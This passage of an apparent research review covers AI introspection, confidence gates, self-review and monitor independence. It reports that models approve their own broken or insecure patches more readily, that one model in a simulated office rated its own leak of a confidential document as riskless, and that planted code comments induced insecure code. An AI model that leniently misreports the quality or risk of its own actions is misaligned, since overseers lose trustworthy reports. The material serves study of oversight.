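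Agents were still too optimistic in other tests from the autumn. In *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), eight models overestimated how much of a task they had completed. Their estimates were more accurate after the task than before it. Kaddour and colleagues found an advantage for early estimates, but that may hold only for software patches or when estimates are judged by ranking. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that agents on average overestimated their own final scores. More information about the task reduced the error, but more reasoning had almost no effect.

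Some forecasts are too cautious. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) found that agents mostly overestimated how long they would need for a task, whereas people usually underestimate. In *rTaste* (2026), agents designed experiments and forecast whether particular results would occur. On average, the probabilities from GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol were too high, and those from Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 were too low. These forecasts are about the world as much as about the agent, so they don't show that the Claude models underrate their own skill.

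*rTaste* also tested whether the agent knew more about its experiment than an outsider. A separate model read only the original research paper and the agent's registered plans, then made forecasts. The agents had a Brier score of 0.192, better than the 0.240 from always predicting the base rate. But their advantage over the outside reader was only 0.006, well within the margin of error, even though they had designed the experiments and read more background.

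## Whether models can observe their own internal states

In *rTaste*, designing an experiment barely helped agents forecast its results. A model might still have information about itself that nobody could get from its inputs and outputs. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of hunger. A person knows she is hungry without watching herself, while everyone else has to infer it from her face or what she tells them. Philosophers call this *privileged access*. In the strict sense, a model *introspects* if its report about itself depends on its internal states and is more accurate than what an outsider could infer from the same inputs and outputs.

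### Introspection or reading a thermometer?

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) uses a looser definition, under which a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the report. The paper's example is a model's *sampling temperature*, a setting that controls how random its output is. The model can't read the setting directly, but it can infer that the temperature is low if its own sentences are dull and predictable. Comșa and Shanahan count this as introspection because some philosophers think that people learn about their own minds in much the same way as they learn about other people's.

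*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) argues that a correct self-report may not be introspection even if the state it describes caused it. In the paper's example, an experimenter takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes up. She correctly concludes that she has a fever, and the fever caused her conclusion, but anyone else could have read the thermometer too. Under the paper's definition, a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than a third party could using the same amount of computation or less.

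They also tested the temperature reports by asking four GPT and Gemini models to write a factual, neutral or crazy sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), and then to judge whether their own temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the actual temperature. They judged their own temperature no more accurately than other models did, and no better than chance.

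Whether an inference from one's own writing counts as "introspection" depends on the definition. The test results are a problem under either definition, because Comșa and Shanahan also require the report to be accurate. Their examples show that a model can report its temperature correctly, but not that it does so more often than it would by chance.

The strict definition of introspection is the useful one for a confidence gate. Suppose another model reads the same bug report and patches as a coding agent and ranks the patches as well as the agent's own confidence does, and adding that confidence to the ranking doesn't improve it. The agent's confidence may still be informative, but only as any competent reader's opinion would be. It may also take less compute to obtain, since the agent has already read the files. Introspection would improve the gate's decisions only if the agent had internal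 information about its errors that the patch and the record of its work don't reveal, and that information affected its score.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

*Looking Inward* (2024), by Binder, Chua and colleagues, provides the best-known evidence for privileged access. They asked models about their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. For example, a model that would continue the phrase "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" should answer "u" when asked what the second character of its output would be. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

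Binder and colleagues trained each model on up to 30,000 such questions about itself. They then trained a second model on the same facts about the first, and tested both on new sets of questions.

| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

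Each model predicted itself more accurately than the other model predicted it, so the difference can't be due to one of them being more capable. More training data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples.

In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it any new questions about itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions about itself matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself would have kept predicting the old behaviour.

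The ability was narrow. Before the special training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Even after it, they failed to predict properties of longer outputs, such as the main character of a story they would write. Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether a hint or a challenge like "Are you sure?" would sway Llama's answer. Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by running the hypothetical prompt internally and reading off a property of the result. That could work for an output of a word or two, but not for one as long as a software patch.

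Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that a model might predict itself best without any special access, because it resembles itself more than it resembles other models. To control for this, they compared models with near-twins, such as copies trained from different random starting points. They recorded which sentence in pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences each of 21 open models assigned a higher probability, then asked the models which sentence was better English. If a model used its own probabilities to answer, its answers should have matched those probabilities better than they matched a near-twin's probabilities.

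In one experiment, a model's answers matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but they matched its own probabilities no better than this similarity effect would predict. The correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, gave the same result.

These findings don't directly contradict those of Binder and colleagues, who trained their models to predict themselves. Models without this training did poorly in both studies. But the two groups would interpret success differently. If a model predicts itself by running its usual computation, a near-twin that runs almost the same computation should do almost as well. Song, Mahowald and Hu would then not count this as privileged access, even though a less similar model still couldn't match the model's predictions. Repeating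 Binder and colleagues' experiment with near-twins would show how much of the model's advantage remains.

The same doubt applies to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which found that a model's own explanation of its answer helps predict its behaviour more than an explanation from another model that gave the same answer. The other models all came from different families, so similarity between the explaining model and the model being predicted could account for some of the benefit.

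### When the text gives the answer away

A model can also appear to read its internal states when it is only reading the prompt. In a 2025 experiment, Li Ji-An and colleagues measured features of a model's internal activity as it read sentences about everyday conduct. They labelled each sentence by whether a feature was high or low, showed the model labelled examples, and asked it to label new sentences. The model did much better than chance, which seemed to require some access to its own activity.

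Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, trained simple classifiers to predict such labels from the input words alone, as represented before the network had processed them. The classifiers matched or outperformed the model. In another test, Singh and colleagues replaced the feature with an arbitrary one unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, and the model's accuracy fell to about that of always giving the more common label. The data support Singh and colleagues on this part of the dispute.

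Ji-An and colleagues had also reported that models can control their internal activity, but the models could have done this just by writing different sentences. Aoki and colleagues therefore had models repeat one fixed sentence 50 times. After each repetition, the model received a score computed from its internal activity and tried to raise it. Any effects were small and inconsistent across models and sets of sentences.

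### Injected concepts

Experimenters can avoid this problem by altering a model's internal activity without changing the text. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with several Claude models. The method has four steps:

1. Record the model's internal activity when the prompt is "Tell me about dust", and subtract its average activity for other words. The difference represents the concept of dust.
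2. Tell the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its activity, and ask whether it detects one.
3. On some trials, add the dust pattern to the model's activity while it processes the question and answers. On others, add nothing.
4. Count a success only if the model reports an injected thought before it mentions dust, identifies the concept correctly and writes coherently.

Lindsey sets four criteria for a model's report about its internal state to count as introspective awareness. The report must be *accurate*, and it must be *grounded*, so that it would change if the internal state changed. It must be *internal*, so the model can't have worked it out from text it has already written. It must also come from a *metacognitive representation*, a state that represents the model's own state. Suppose an experimenter stimulates the concept of love in a model and asks what it is thinking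 about. If the model answers "love", it may only have had an impulse to produce that word. Asking whether it notices anything unusual is a better test, because an impulse to write "love" doesn't by itself lead to the answer "yes".

Claude Opus 4.1 correctly reported an injected thought in about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the best layer of the network and a suitable injection strength. It never reported one in 100 trials without an injection. The same injections didn't make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so they weren't just making it more agreeable. But when Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 trials suggested introspection. Lindsey stresses that failure is the norm, and doesn't claim to have directly shown a metacognitive representation.

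Singh and colleagues accept that the injection test requires privileged access, but they question what the model is detecting. In Lindsey's trials, something is unusual exactly when someone has altered the model's activity, so a model could answer correctly by detecting only that something is unusual. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, and nothing was injected. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often reported an injected thought on these trials too. When Singh and colleagues offered "manipulation through the text" as a third answer, neither model could reliably tell it from an injection. They conclude that a general sensitivity to irregularities could explain the reports, but they don't conclude that the models are incapable of introspection. They couldn't test Opus 4.1 because outsiders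 have no access to its internal activity.

### Tracing a report through the network

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) investigates which parts of a network produce such reports. Zou and colleagues marked ten positions in a prompt and injected a concept at one of them or at none. Three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters had to name the position or answer "none". On average, the models named the right position in 44% to 66% of the injection trials, where guessing would give 10%. They correctly answered "none" in 63% to 89% of the other trials. Zou and colleagues had chosen the injection settings and concepts that worked best in earlier trials, so the models would probably do worse on concepts chosen at random.

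Zou and colleagues then examined *attention heads*, which carry information from one position in the text to another. In each model, a set of 32 heads in the middle layers influenced whether the model reported an injection, and one or two heads in a later layer helped determine which position it named. When they made the later heads attend to a different position, the models most often named that position instead. Resetting the middle-layer heads to their normal activity made the models answer "none" more often, even when the later heads still carried the location. This is good evidence that the reports are grounded, since interfering with the route from the internal state to the answer changes the answer.

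In reply to Singh and colleagues, Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an anomaly can be introspection, as long as the anomaly is internal and the report meets Lindsey's criteria. They also offer some evidence that the models don't react to just any disturbance. Accuracy was below chance when they injected random patterns of the same size, and it was low when they put the concept's name in the text without an injection. This evidence doesn't settle the matter, because a single word is a much weaker manipulation than telling a model that it is obsessed.

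The remaining disagreement is mostly about definition. Singh and colleagues want evidence of a state that represents another state. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the model's activity exceeds some level, which could be highly reliable without monitoring anything in their sense. A developer building a gate doesn't need to resolve this, because a crude rule that reliably caught errors would serve her as well as self-awareness would. She does need to know which facts the signal tracks, and the experiments so far have concerned injected concepts rather than mistakes.

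Injected concepts may also be unusually easy to detect. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered one of nine sentences inside the model OLMo 3 32B. The model identified the altered sentence 89.6% of the time, and a simple classifier reading its internal activity did so 99.1% of the time. Even in an untrained network with random weights, the classifier reached 37.2%, against 11% by chance. The alteration thus leaves an obvious trace, and a model that can report it may be unable to report anything subtler. The model's accuracy fell to 37.7% when Rubin and colleagues made the alteration six layers later in the network.

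Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, studied something closer to an ordinary internal state. They trained a model to choose products for fictional characters whose preferences, about things like noise and price, were never stated to it. Early in training, its choices followed these preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but its descriptions of how it chose were poor (0.25). Later, the descriptions became accurate too (0.83), without any training on them. A system can therefore act on a state long before it can describe that state accurately. Atkinson and colleagues then compared the parts of the network that contributed to choosing with those that contributed to describing. On a scale where 1 means complete overlap, the similarity averaged 0.34 in models with accurate descriptions and 0.08 in models with inaccurate ones. A developer might one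 day use such a comparison to judge whether a self-report is grounded without trusting the report itself.

### Do models know more than outsiders about their own errors?

Two studies tested whether models have privileged access to whether their own answers are right, which is the information a gate needs. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict which exam questions each of them would get right. Llama's predictions about itself were 77.6% accurate, and Qwen's predictions about Llama were 78.2% accurate. These figures alone are weak evidence either way, because Llama answers about 78% of such questions correctly and always predicting success would have been about as accurate.

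When the predictors could also see the answers, Qwen judged both models' answers more accurately than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects. An outside judge who knows the right answer has a better basis for judging than a model that relies only on its own internal state.

Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model than Llama3-70B, was trained on the graded answers of eight models. At an error rate of 5%, a gate using its scores had 30% more coverage than one using Llama3-70B's own confidence. Only Qwen3-8B was trained to assess answers, so the comparison shows the value of graded answers more than any lack of introspection in Llama3-70B.

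Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, suspected that such comparisons hide privileged knowledge because models tend to fail on the same questions. If two models usually fail together, internal activity that predicts one model's failures also predicts the other's. They trained probes on the internal activity of three models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, as the models read questions. Some probes predicted whether the same model would answer correctly, and others predicted whether a different model would. Across all the questions, a model's own activity gave little or no advantage. They then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, which were about a fifth of the factual questions and a quarter of the mathematical ones. On these, a model's own activity gave an advantage of about 5% for factual questions but none for mathematical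 ones.

This comparison puts the outsider at a disadvantage. It keeps only the questions that exactly one of the two models answers correctly, so any sign that the other model succeeded is misleading evidence about the first. But the same disadvantage produced no gap in mathematics, which suggests that the factual advantage is at least partly real. However, a classifier extracted this information from the models' activity, and the models themselves might not be able to report it. The advantage also applies only to the minority of questions on which the models differ, so an ordinary gate would gain little from it.

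### A settled answer can be wrong

Suppose a coding agent had none of these limits and could report its internal states perfectly. It has learned that a certain function reads "03/04" as 3 April, which was once true, but the current version reads it as 4 March. The agent recalls only the old rule, with a probability of 99%, and reports "this answer feels settled". The report is accurate and grounded in the agent's internal state, and it may describe something no outsider knew. But the answer is wrong, and a gate that relies on the report will merge a broken patch.

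The agent's introspection has worked perfectly, but its belief about the function is false, and it could find that out only by looking at the function. Binder and colleagues note this difference between their task and judging correctness. The second character of a model's answer depends only on the answer, but whether the answer is right depends on the world, which the model cannot access directly.

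If a report R reveals an internal state S exactly and contains nothing else, then

P(right | R) = P(right | S)

An agent's report of its internal state can't predict correctness better than the state itself can. Suppose the agent answers 1,000 questions about a familiar library and truthfully reports that 800 of its answers feel settled. If 720 of those are right, a gate that accepts settled answers has a selective risk of 10%. Then the library's developers change many of its functions. The agent again truthfully reports 800 settled answers, but only 400 are right. The selective risk is now 50%, and more accurate introspection wouldn't reduce it because the reports are already accurate.

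Introspection could still help a gate catch guesses, much as disagreement among repeated answers does. The factual advantage that Ashuach and colleagues found may reflect whether the model has stored anything relevant. The advantage grows in later layers, which they interpret as a sign that the model is retrieving stored facts. But retrieving a false fact may look much the same as retrieving a true one. Ashuach and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chi and others, which found that models' internal states when recalling incorrect knowledge were indistinguishable from those behind correct answers.

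A report can also be useful to a gate without being faithful to the model's state. Suppose a model has learned from graded answers that its beliefs about date functions are usually outdated. It might then report 30% confidence in an answer that it would repeat ten times out of ten. That figure greatly understates how settled the answer is, but it may accurately estimate the chance that the answer is right. Developers who reward the model for faithfully describing its internal state would train this correction away.

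## What happens when a model reviews its own work

A model may catch an error by checking its answer, even if it was as confident in that answer as it would be in a correct one. In *self-review*, a model judges its own answer or action. For example, a coding agent writes a patch and then decides whether to approve it. The reviewer has the same parameters as the writer, so it can improve on the first attempt only if checking takes less knowledge than producing, or if the review brings out knowledge that the model had but didn't use.

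### When checking is easier than producing

Solving x³ − 4x² − 7x + 10 = 0 takes some work, but checking x = 5 only requires substitution: 125 − 100 − 35 + 10 = 0. Substituting x = 4 gives −18, so this check can reject a wrong answer, unlike Roxanne's log. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) makes the same point about deductions. A model can check a proof by testing whether each step follows, which is easier than finding a chain of steps from the premises to the conclusion.

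Checking can be easier than answering even when there is nothing to calculate. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, asked GPT-5.4 for the final scores of basketball games played around 2013. It gave the right score half the time. When they showed it a score and asked whether it was correct, it accepted 80% of the true scores and rejected 88% of the false ones.

By Bayes' rule, approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right by

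P(approve | right) / P(approve | wrong)

Here the ratio is 0.80 / 0.12, or about 6.7. If an answer has a 50% chance of being right, approval raises that to 87%.

This calculation overstates how well self-review works, because the researchers supplied the false scores. A model has already found its own wrong answer likely, so it may be less inclined to reject it. Davidson and colleagues also trained small models on invented facts and then changed the facts. The models began to give the new answers but still accepted the old ones as true. Similarly, a coding agent with outdated knowledge of a date function might write its patch for the current version but still approve a patch written for the old one.

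Checking an answer is no easier than producing it when the check requires solving the same problem again. To check the claim that an X-ray shows fluid around the left lung, a model has to look at the X-ray and recognise fluid, which it also had to do to answer.

When self-review approves a wrong answer, there are three possible causes:

- **Leniency towards its own turn.** The model would have rejected the same answer if it had come from someone else.
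- **Anchoring on a plausible answer.** The model accepts the answer because it looks right, whoever wrote it, but would notice the error if asked a more specific question.
- **Missing knowledge.** The model can't tell the right answer from the wrong one, however anyone asks.

A new context can remove leniency, and a better prompt can reduce anchoring. Neither gives the model knowledge it lacks.

### Leniency towards one's own turn

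A chat model reads a conversation as a series of turns, each marked as the user's or its own. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether a model judges an action differently when the action appears in its own turn. They used ten models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compared three formats:

- *New context*: the user presents the action in a fresh conversation and asks for a rating.
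- *Previous turn*: the action appears as the model's own earlier turn, and the user then asks for a rating.
- *Same turn*: the model produces the action and rates it in a single response.

The action is the same in all three, so a difference in ratings can't come from a difference in quality.

In one experiment, models wrote patches for problems from the software benchmark SWE-bench and rated their correctness, and the benchmark's tests showed which patches worked. GPT-5's ratings of its own patches had an AUROC of 0.99 in a new context, 0.92 when the patch was in a previous turn, and 0.89 in the same turn. This means it misranked about 1 in 100 pairs of a working and a broken patch in a new context, and 11 in 100 in the same turn. Its ratings rose more for broken patches than for working ones when it rated them in the same turn instead of a new context, so a developer could not fully correct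 for the increase by raising the threshold for accepting a patch.

Khullar and colleagues found similar shifts in judgements of risk. They planted code comments instructing the models to write something insecure, kept the patches in which the models complied, and asked the models whether to approve them. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as the model's own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new context, but 0 when it had leaked the document itself. Such shifts in the opposite direction were 5 to 10 times rarer.

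Merely naming the patch's author had little effect on its rating. When the patch was in the user's turn, ratings typically differed by no more than half a point out of 10 between prompts that attributed it to the model, to another model or to nobody. Letting the model reason more didn't consistently reduce the bias.

Whether a model actually wrote a patch matters more than whether the patch is presented as its own. Khullar and colleagues had each model rate patches by all the others, placed in its own turn as if it had written them. Ratings rose mainly when the writer and the reviewer were the same model, which rules out the explanation that the format alone makes any model more generous. They suspect that models recognise their own work. The models also judged essays on ethical dilemmas that they had not written, and seven of the ten were harsher on average when an essay appeared as their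 own.

Tests on fixed examples can therefore overstate how well self-review works in use. A developer might collect patches written by other models or by people, insert each one into the reviewing model's turn, and measure how well the model tells good patches from bad. When Claude Sonnet 4 reviewed GPT-5's patches this way, its AUROC was 0.99 in both the previous-turn and same-turn formats. A developer relying on this test would expect an AUROC of 0.99 but might get 0.89 in use. To certify a threshold for self-review, a developer has to calibrate it on the model's own actions and have the model judge them in the format the gate will use.

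The remedy is easy to apply, because it only requires moving the action to a new context. But the AUROC of 0.99 is not typical of reviews in a new context. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, which used harder tasks, separate agents did little better than chance at judging finished patches. Those agents had not written the patches in the same conversation, so their errors must have had other causes. Khullar and colleagues' tasks were also short, and it is unclear how strong the bias is after hundreds of turns of work.

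### The self-correction blind spot

Leniency also appears when nobody asks for a review. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gave 14 open models without reasoning training a question followed by a wrong answer, such as "1 + 1 = 3". In one condition the error was in the user's message, and in the other it was at the start of the model's own reply. Tsui then let the model continue and recorded how often it reached the right answer. The *self-correction blind spot* is

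1 − (success rate after its own error) / (success rate after the user's error)

If a model corrects 80% of the errors that come from the user but only 28% of the same errors in its own reply, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across the 14 models. The models didn't lack the knowledge to correct these errors, since they could correct the same ones when they came from the user.

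Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. It raised the success rate of Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode off, from 4.5% to 79.3%. Tsui traces the problem to training data. People write and prefer polished answers, so the examples typically used to train assistants contain no words like "wait" or "however" that mark a correction. Data generated by reasoning models contain many of these words, and reasoning models themselves had little or no blind spot. Training one small model on 5,306 examples of such data reduced its blind spot by 76%.

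Reasoning removes the blind spot but not the bias that Khullar and colleagues found, possibly because the tasks differ. A model that continues past its own error without noticing it needs something to make it stop and check, which reasoning training provides. Khullar and colleagues' models had already been asked for a judgement, and still gave one that was too favourable.

The 64.5% figure was measured on planted errors, so it doesn't show how many real mistakes a model could correct. Tsui also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, or had it and failed to use it.

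### What a fresh reviewer misses

Moving a review to a new context removes the model's turn, but it can also remove information. Farrag (2026) measured this loss in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*. Farrag had a model plant nine defects in each of 47 software design documents, and wrote conversations in which a developer and an assistant agreed on the design. For example, the developer might ask for chat commands to expire after 60 seconds, while the document has them expire after five minutes. Two reviewers, both fresh sessions of the same Claude Opus model, looked for the defects. One saw only the document, and the other also saw the conversation, presented as its own earlier exchange.

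| Defect | Found with the conversation | Found with the document alone |
|---|---|---|
| The document leaves out an agreed decision | 94.8% | 62.4% |
| The document contradicts an agreed requirement | 98.3% | 0.2% |
| The document is wrong or inconsistent in itself | 87.5% | 88.4% |

The 0.2% is low by design, because Farrag kept only contradictions that nobody could detect from the document alone. Despite the result in the last row, a reviewer that sees its own conversation may still be lenient, because the defects were planted and models are most lenient towards errors they made themselves. The practical lesson is to give a fresh reviewer the requirements as well as the work.

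The evidence that a fresh session finds more errors is weaker than Khullar and colleagues' results would suggest. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documents and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Reviews in a fresh session had an F1 score of 28.6%, against 27.1% for a single review in the original session and 21.7% for a second review there. Song first reported that the fresh session had a clear advantage over the single review, but withdrew that conclusion after finding that the records of one run could not be verified. These errors were also planted, so the experiment may have missed much of the leniency.

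Self-review can also be too harsh. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solve 100 olympiad mathematics problems, and it got 52 right. Gemini then reviewed each solution in a separate call, as did gpt-oss-20b, a model from another family. Gemini rejected 85% of the wrong answers but also 35% of the right ones, while gpt-oss-20b rejected 56% of the wrong answers and 2% of the right ones.

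Which reviewer is better depends on what happens after a rejection. Tanveer returned rejected solutions to the first model for revision. Final accuracy rose to 64% with the outside reviewer and to 58% with self-review, a gain that could be due to chance. If rejected answers were withheld instead, self-review would have been safer but would have released far fewer answers. By Tanveer's counts, it would have released 41 answers, 7 of them wrong (a selective risk of 17%), while the outside reviewer would have released 72, 21 of them wrong (29%). This is a small pilot, and the outside reviewer was at a disadvantage because Tanveer counted its unreadable reviews, 16% of the total, as approvals.

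### Checking by solving again

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which checking an answer is about as hard as finding it. Six open models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters answered questions about medical images from five datasets. Each model then judged its own answers in a new context. The researchers call this audit VeriMap.

On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers and about 84% of their right ones, so approval was only weak evidence that an answer was right. If half of a model's answers are right, approval raises the chance that a given answer is right only from 50% to about 54%.

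The researchers then had each model judge the wrong answers of all six, without saying which model had written them. All six were more likely to accept their own errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times higher after adjusting for how readily each model accepts errors in general and how convincing each model's errors are. For instance, a model that accepts 60% of other models' errors would accept 78% of its own at an odds ratio of 2.3, and 93% at 8.5.

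The models reviewed their answers in a new context without their own earlier turn, so the presence of that turn can't explain why they accepted their own errors. A preference for their own style may be part of the explanation, since they also tended to favour their own right answers. But in a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the preference for their own answers was on average 7 percentage points stronger when those answers were wrong. Models therefore seem to accept their own errors partly because they misread the image in the same way twice.

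To test whether the model was anchoring on the proposed answer, Jin and colleagues hid the wrong answer and had the model solve the problem again. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer repeated the original error or was compatible with it. In a stricter count, only about 8% of the new answers were right. If anchoring had been the main problem, hiding the answer should have helped much more.

Anchoring does occur, though. The researchers took 68 yes-or-no questions on which one of the models, Phi-4-Multimodal, had accepted an answer, and tested it with both that answer and the opposite. It accepted both on 63 of the 68, so its approval on those questions was no evidence that an answer was correct.

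### Letting an observation settle the verdict

Jin and colleagues' repair, MirageCheck, replaces the general question "Is this answer correct?" with a specific one that the image can answer. It applies only to answers that the model has already accepted, and uses the same model throughout:

1. The model answers the original question again in a new context, without seeing its first answer. This produces a rival answer.
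2. In the *Contrast* step, the model sees both answers but not the image. It writes a neutral question about what in the image would tell them apart.
3. In the *Measure* step, the model sees the image and the new question but neither answer. It records what it observes.
4. In the *Bind* step, the model sees this record and the two answers in random order, without knowing which came first. It picks the one that the record supports. If that is the rival, the model's approval of the first answer lapses.

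Suppose the first answer is "pneumonia" and the rival is "fluid around the lung". Fluid usually fills the sharp corner between the diaphragm and the chest wall, so the question in the Contrast step might be whether that corner is sharp or filled in. A model that isn't shown any diagnosis only has to describe the corner. If it records "filled in", "pneumonia" is no longer approved.

The rival answer determines what to look for but doesn't count as a vote against the first answer, because a second opinion from the same model is often wrong too. On two of the datasets, counting the rival as a vote left verdict accuracy at 63.0%, while basing the verdict on the observation raised it to 64.3% and cut the share of wrong answers accepted from 63% to 48%.

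Across all five datasets, MirageCheck reduced the share of wrong answers accepted from a little over 70% to between 40% and 45%. The second figure is a range because the paper's averages by dataset don't match its averages by model. The advantage over the best competing method also depends on which averages are used, and is either 19.4 or 14.6 percentage points. The paper's summary uses 14.6.

Some of this improvement comes from rejecting more answers of every kind. The share of right answers rejected rose from under 20% to over 35%. *Balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, rose from about 55% to about 61%. A reviewer that guesses scores 50%. If half the answers are right, an approved answer now has about a 61% chance of being right, up from 54%. The gain is real but far too small to let the reviewer decide which medical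 decisions go ahead. The method also takes about nine calls to the model per case, though it did much better than a majority vote of nine plain reviews on the two datasets used to compare them.

MirageCheck helped more when models used their own reviews to revise their answers. After five rounds of plain self-review, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. With MirageCheck it was 41.3%, so the better reviews prevented the decline but did not make the answers noticeably more accurate.

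A specific question can likewise overcome a model's anchoring on a patch. For example, prompting the model to look for bugs exposed the omission in the OpenLibrary patch.

### When the knowledge is missing

MirageCheck did not help models tell right answers from wrong ones on the hardest of the five datasets, which tests expert medical knowledge. A model can describe a shadow accurately without knowing which disease causes it. Balanced accuracy was 52% with and without MirageCheck.

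Davidson and colleagues found the same limit with facts. In their experiments, models learned to recognise a fact before they could recall it, but with too little training data they could do neither. Self-review helps most when a model can recognise the right answer but often fails to produce it. More reasoning effort did not meaningfully change how well GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 recalled or checked facts overall.

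A relevant fact from outside can help a model judge an answer when another look doesn't. In a further experiment, Jin and colleagues had five small models judge proposed answers about whether a marked region lay in the left or right half of an image, or in the upper or lower half. The models gave a correct verdict in 48% of attempts. This rose to 57% when the researchers supplied the coordinate that settled the question, and was 44% when they supplied the other coordinate, which was true but irrelevant. The models often failed to use the relevant coordinate even when they were given it.

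A model that lacks knowledge may still review its work very consistently. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had ten leading models of 2024 and 2025 produce something to a specification, such as an example of a medical concept, and then judge whether it met the specification. They compared how often each model agreed with itself to how often it repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. Models that agreed with themselves more also repeated more of the mistakes, even after adjusting for their scores on a medical exam. The pattern held only between models; within a single model, agreement on a concept didn't predict mistakes about it. A comparison of ten models is modest evidence, and it doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes. But it is a reason not to use frequent self-agreement as a criterion for choosing a model to review its own work.

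*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model to produce better answers did not improve its judgement of them to the same degree, while training it to check its own answers improved both the answers and the judgement.

An agent can sometimes use tools to find a fact it lacks. If it has an outdated belief about how a function reads dates, it will probably still hold that belief after rereading the patch in a new context, but running the function once would show that it is wrong.

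## What makes a monitor independent

A developer who doubts a system's review of its own work can use a *monitor*, which is anything outside the system that checks its actions, such as another company's model, a set of tests or an engineer. But a monitor can still make the same mistakes as the system. If old documentation leads a coding agent to write a patch that wrongly assumes a date function reads "03/04" as 3 April, another company's model trained on the same documentation may well approve the patch. A monitor's name or owner is therefore at most a clue to its independence, which depends on whether its errors overlap with the system's.

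### How often both fail

Suppose an agent's patch is broken with probability a, and the monitor misjudges a patch with probability b, either by approving a broken one or by rejecting a working one. A *false acceptance* is the approval of a wrong answer or action, so it occurs when the agent and the monitor both go wrong on the same patch. Let r be the correlation between the two kinds of error. It is zero if the monitor misjudges broken and working patches equally often, and positive if it misjudges broken ones more often. By the definition of correlation,

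P(both fail) = ab + r√(a(1−a)b(1−b))

The first term is the rate at which the errors would coincide by chance, and the second is the excess due to correlation. If a and b are both 10%, the agent and the monitor both fail 1% of the time when r = 0 and 3.7% of the time when r = 0.3. These are the results for 1,000 patches:

| | r = 0 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Broken patches approved, out of 100 | 10 | 37 |
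| Working patches rejected, out of 900 | 90 | 63 |
| Wrong verdicts | 100 | 100 |
| Share of approved patches that are broken | 1.2% | 4.2% |

Both monitors are right 90% of the time, but the first passes 10% of the agent's errors and the second passes 37%. A developer who knows only a monitor's accuracy can't tell which of the two she has.

If she doesn't know r, the two error rates still set limits:

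max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(a, b)

When both rates are 10%, the joint rate can be anywhere from 0 to 10%. A monitor that approves everything reaches the upper limit, since it is right about the 900 working patches and wrong about all the broken ones. A monitor at the lower limit catches every broken patch and makes all its mistakes on working ones, which gives a slightly negative correlation (−0.11). Zero correlation is therefore a useful benchmark, but a monitor can do better.

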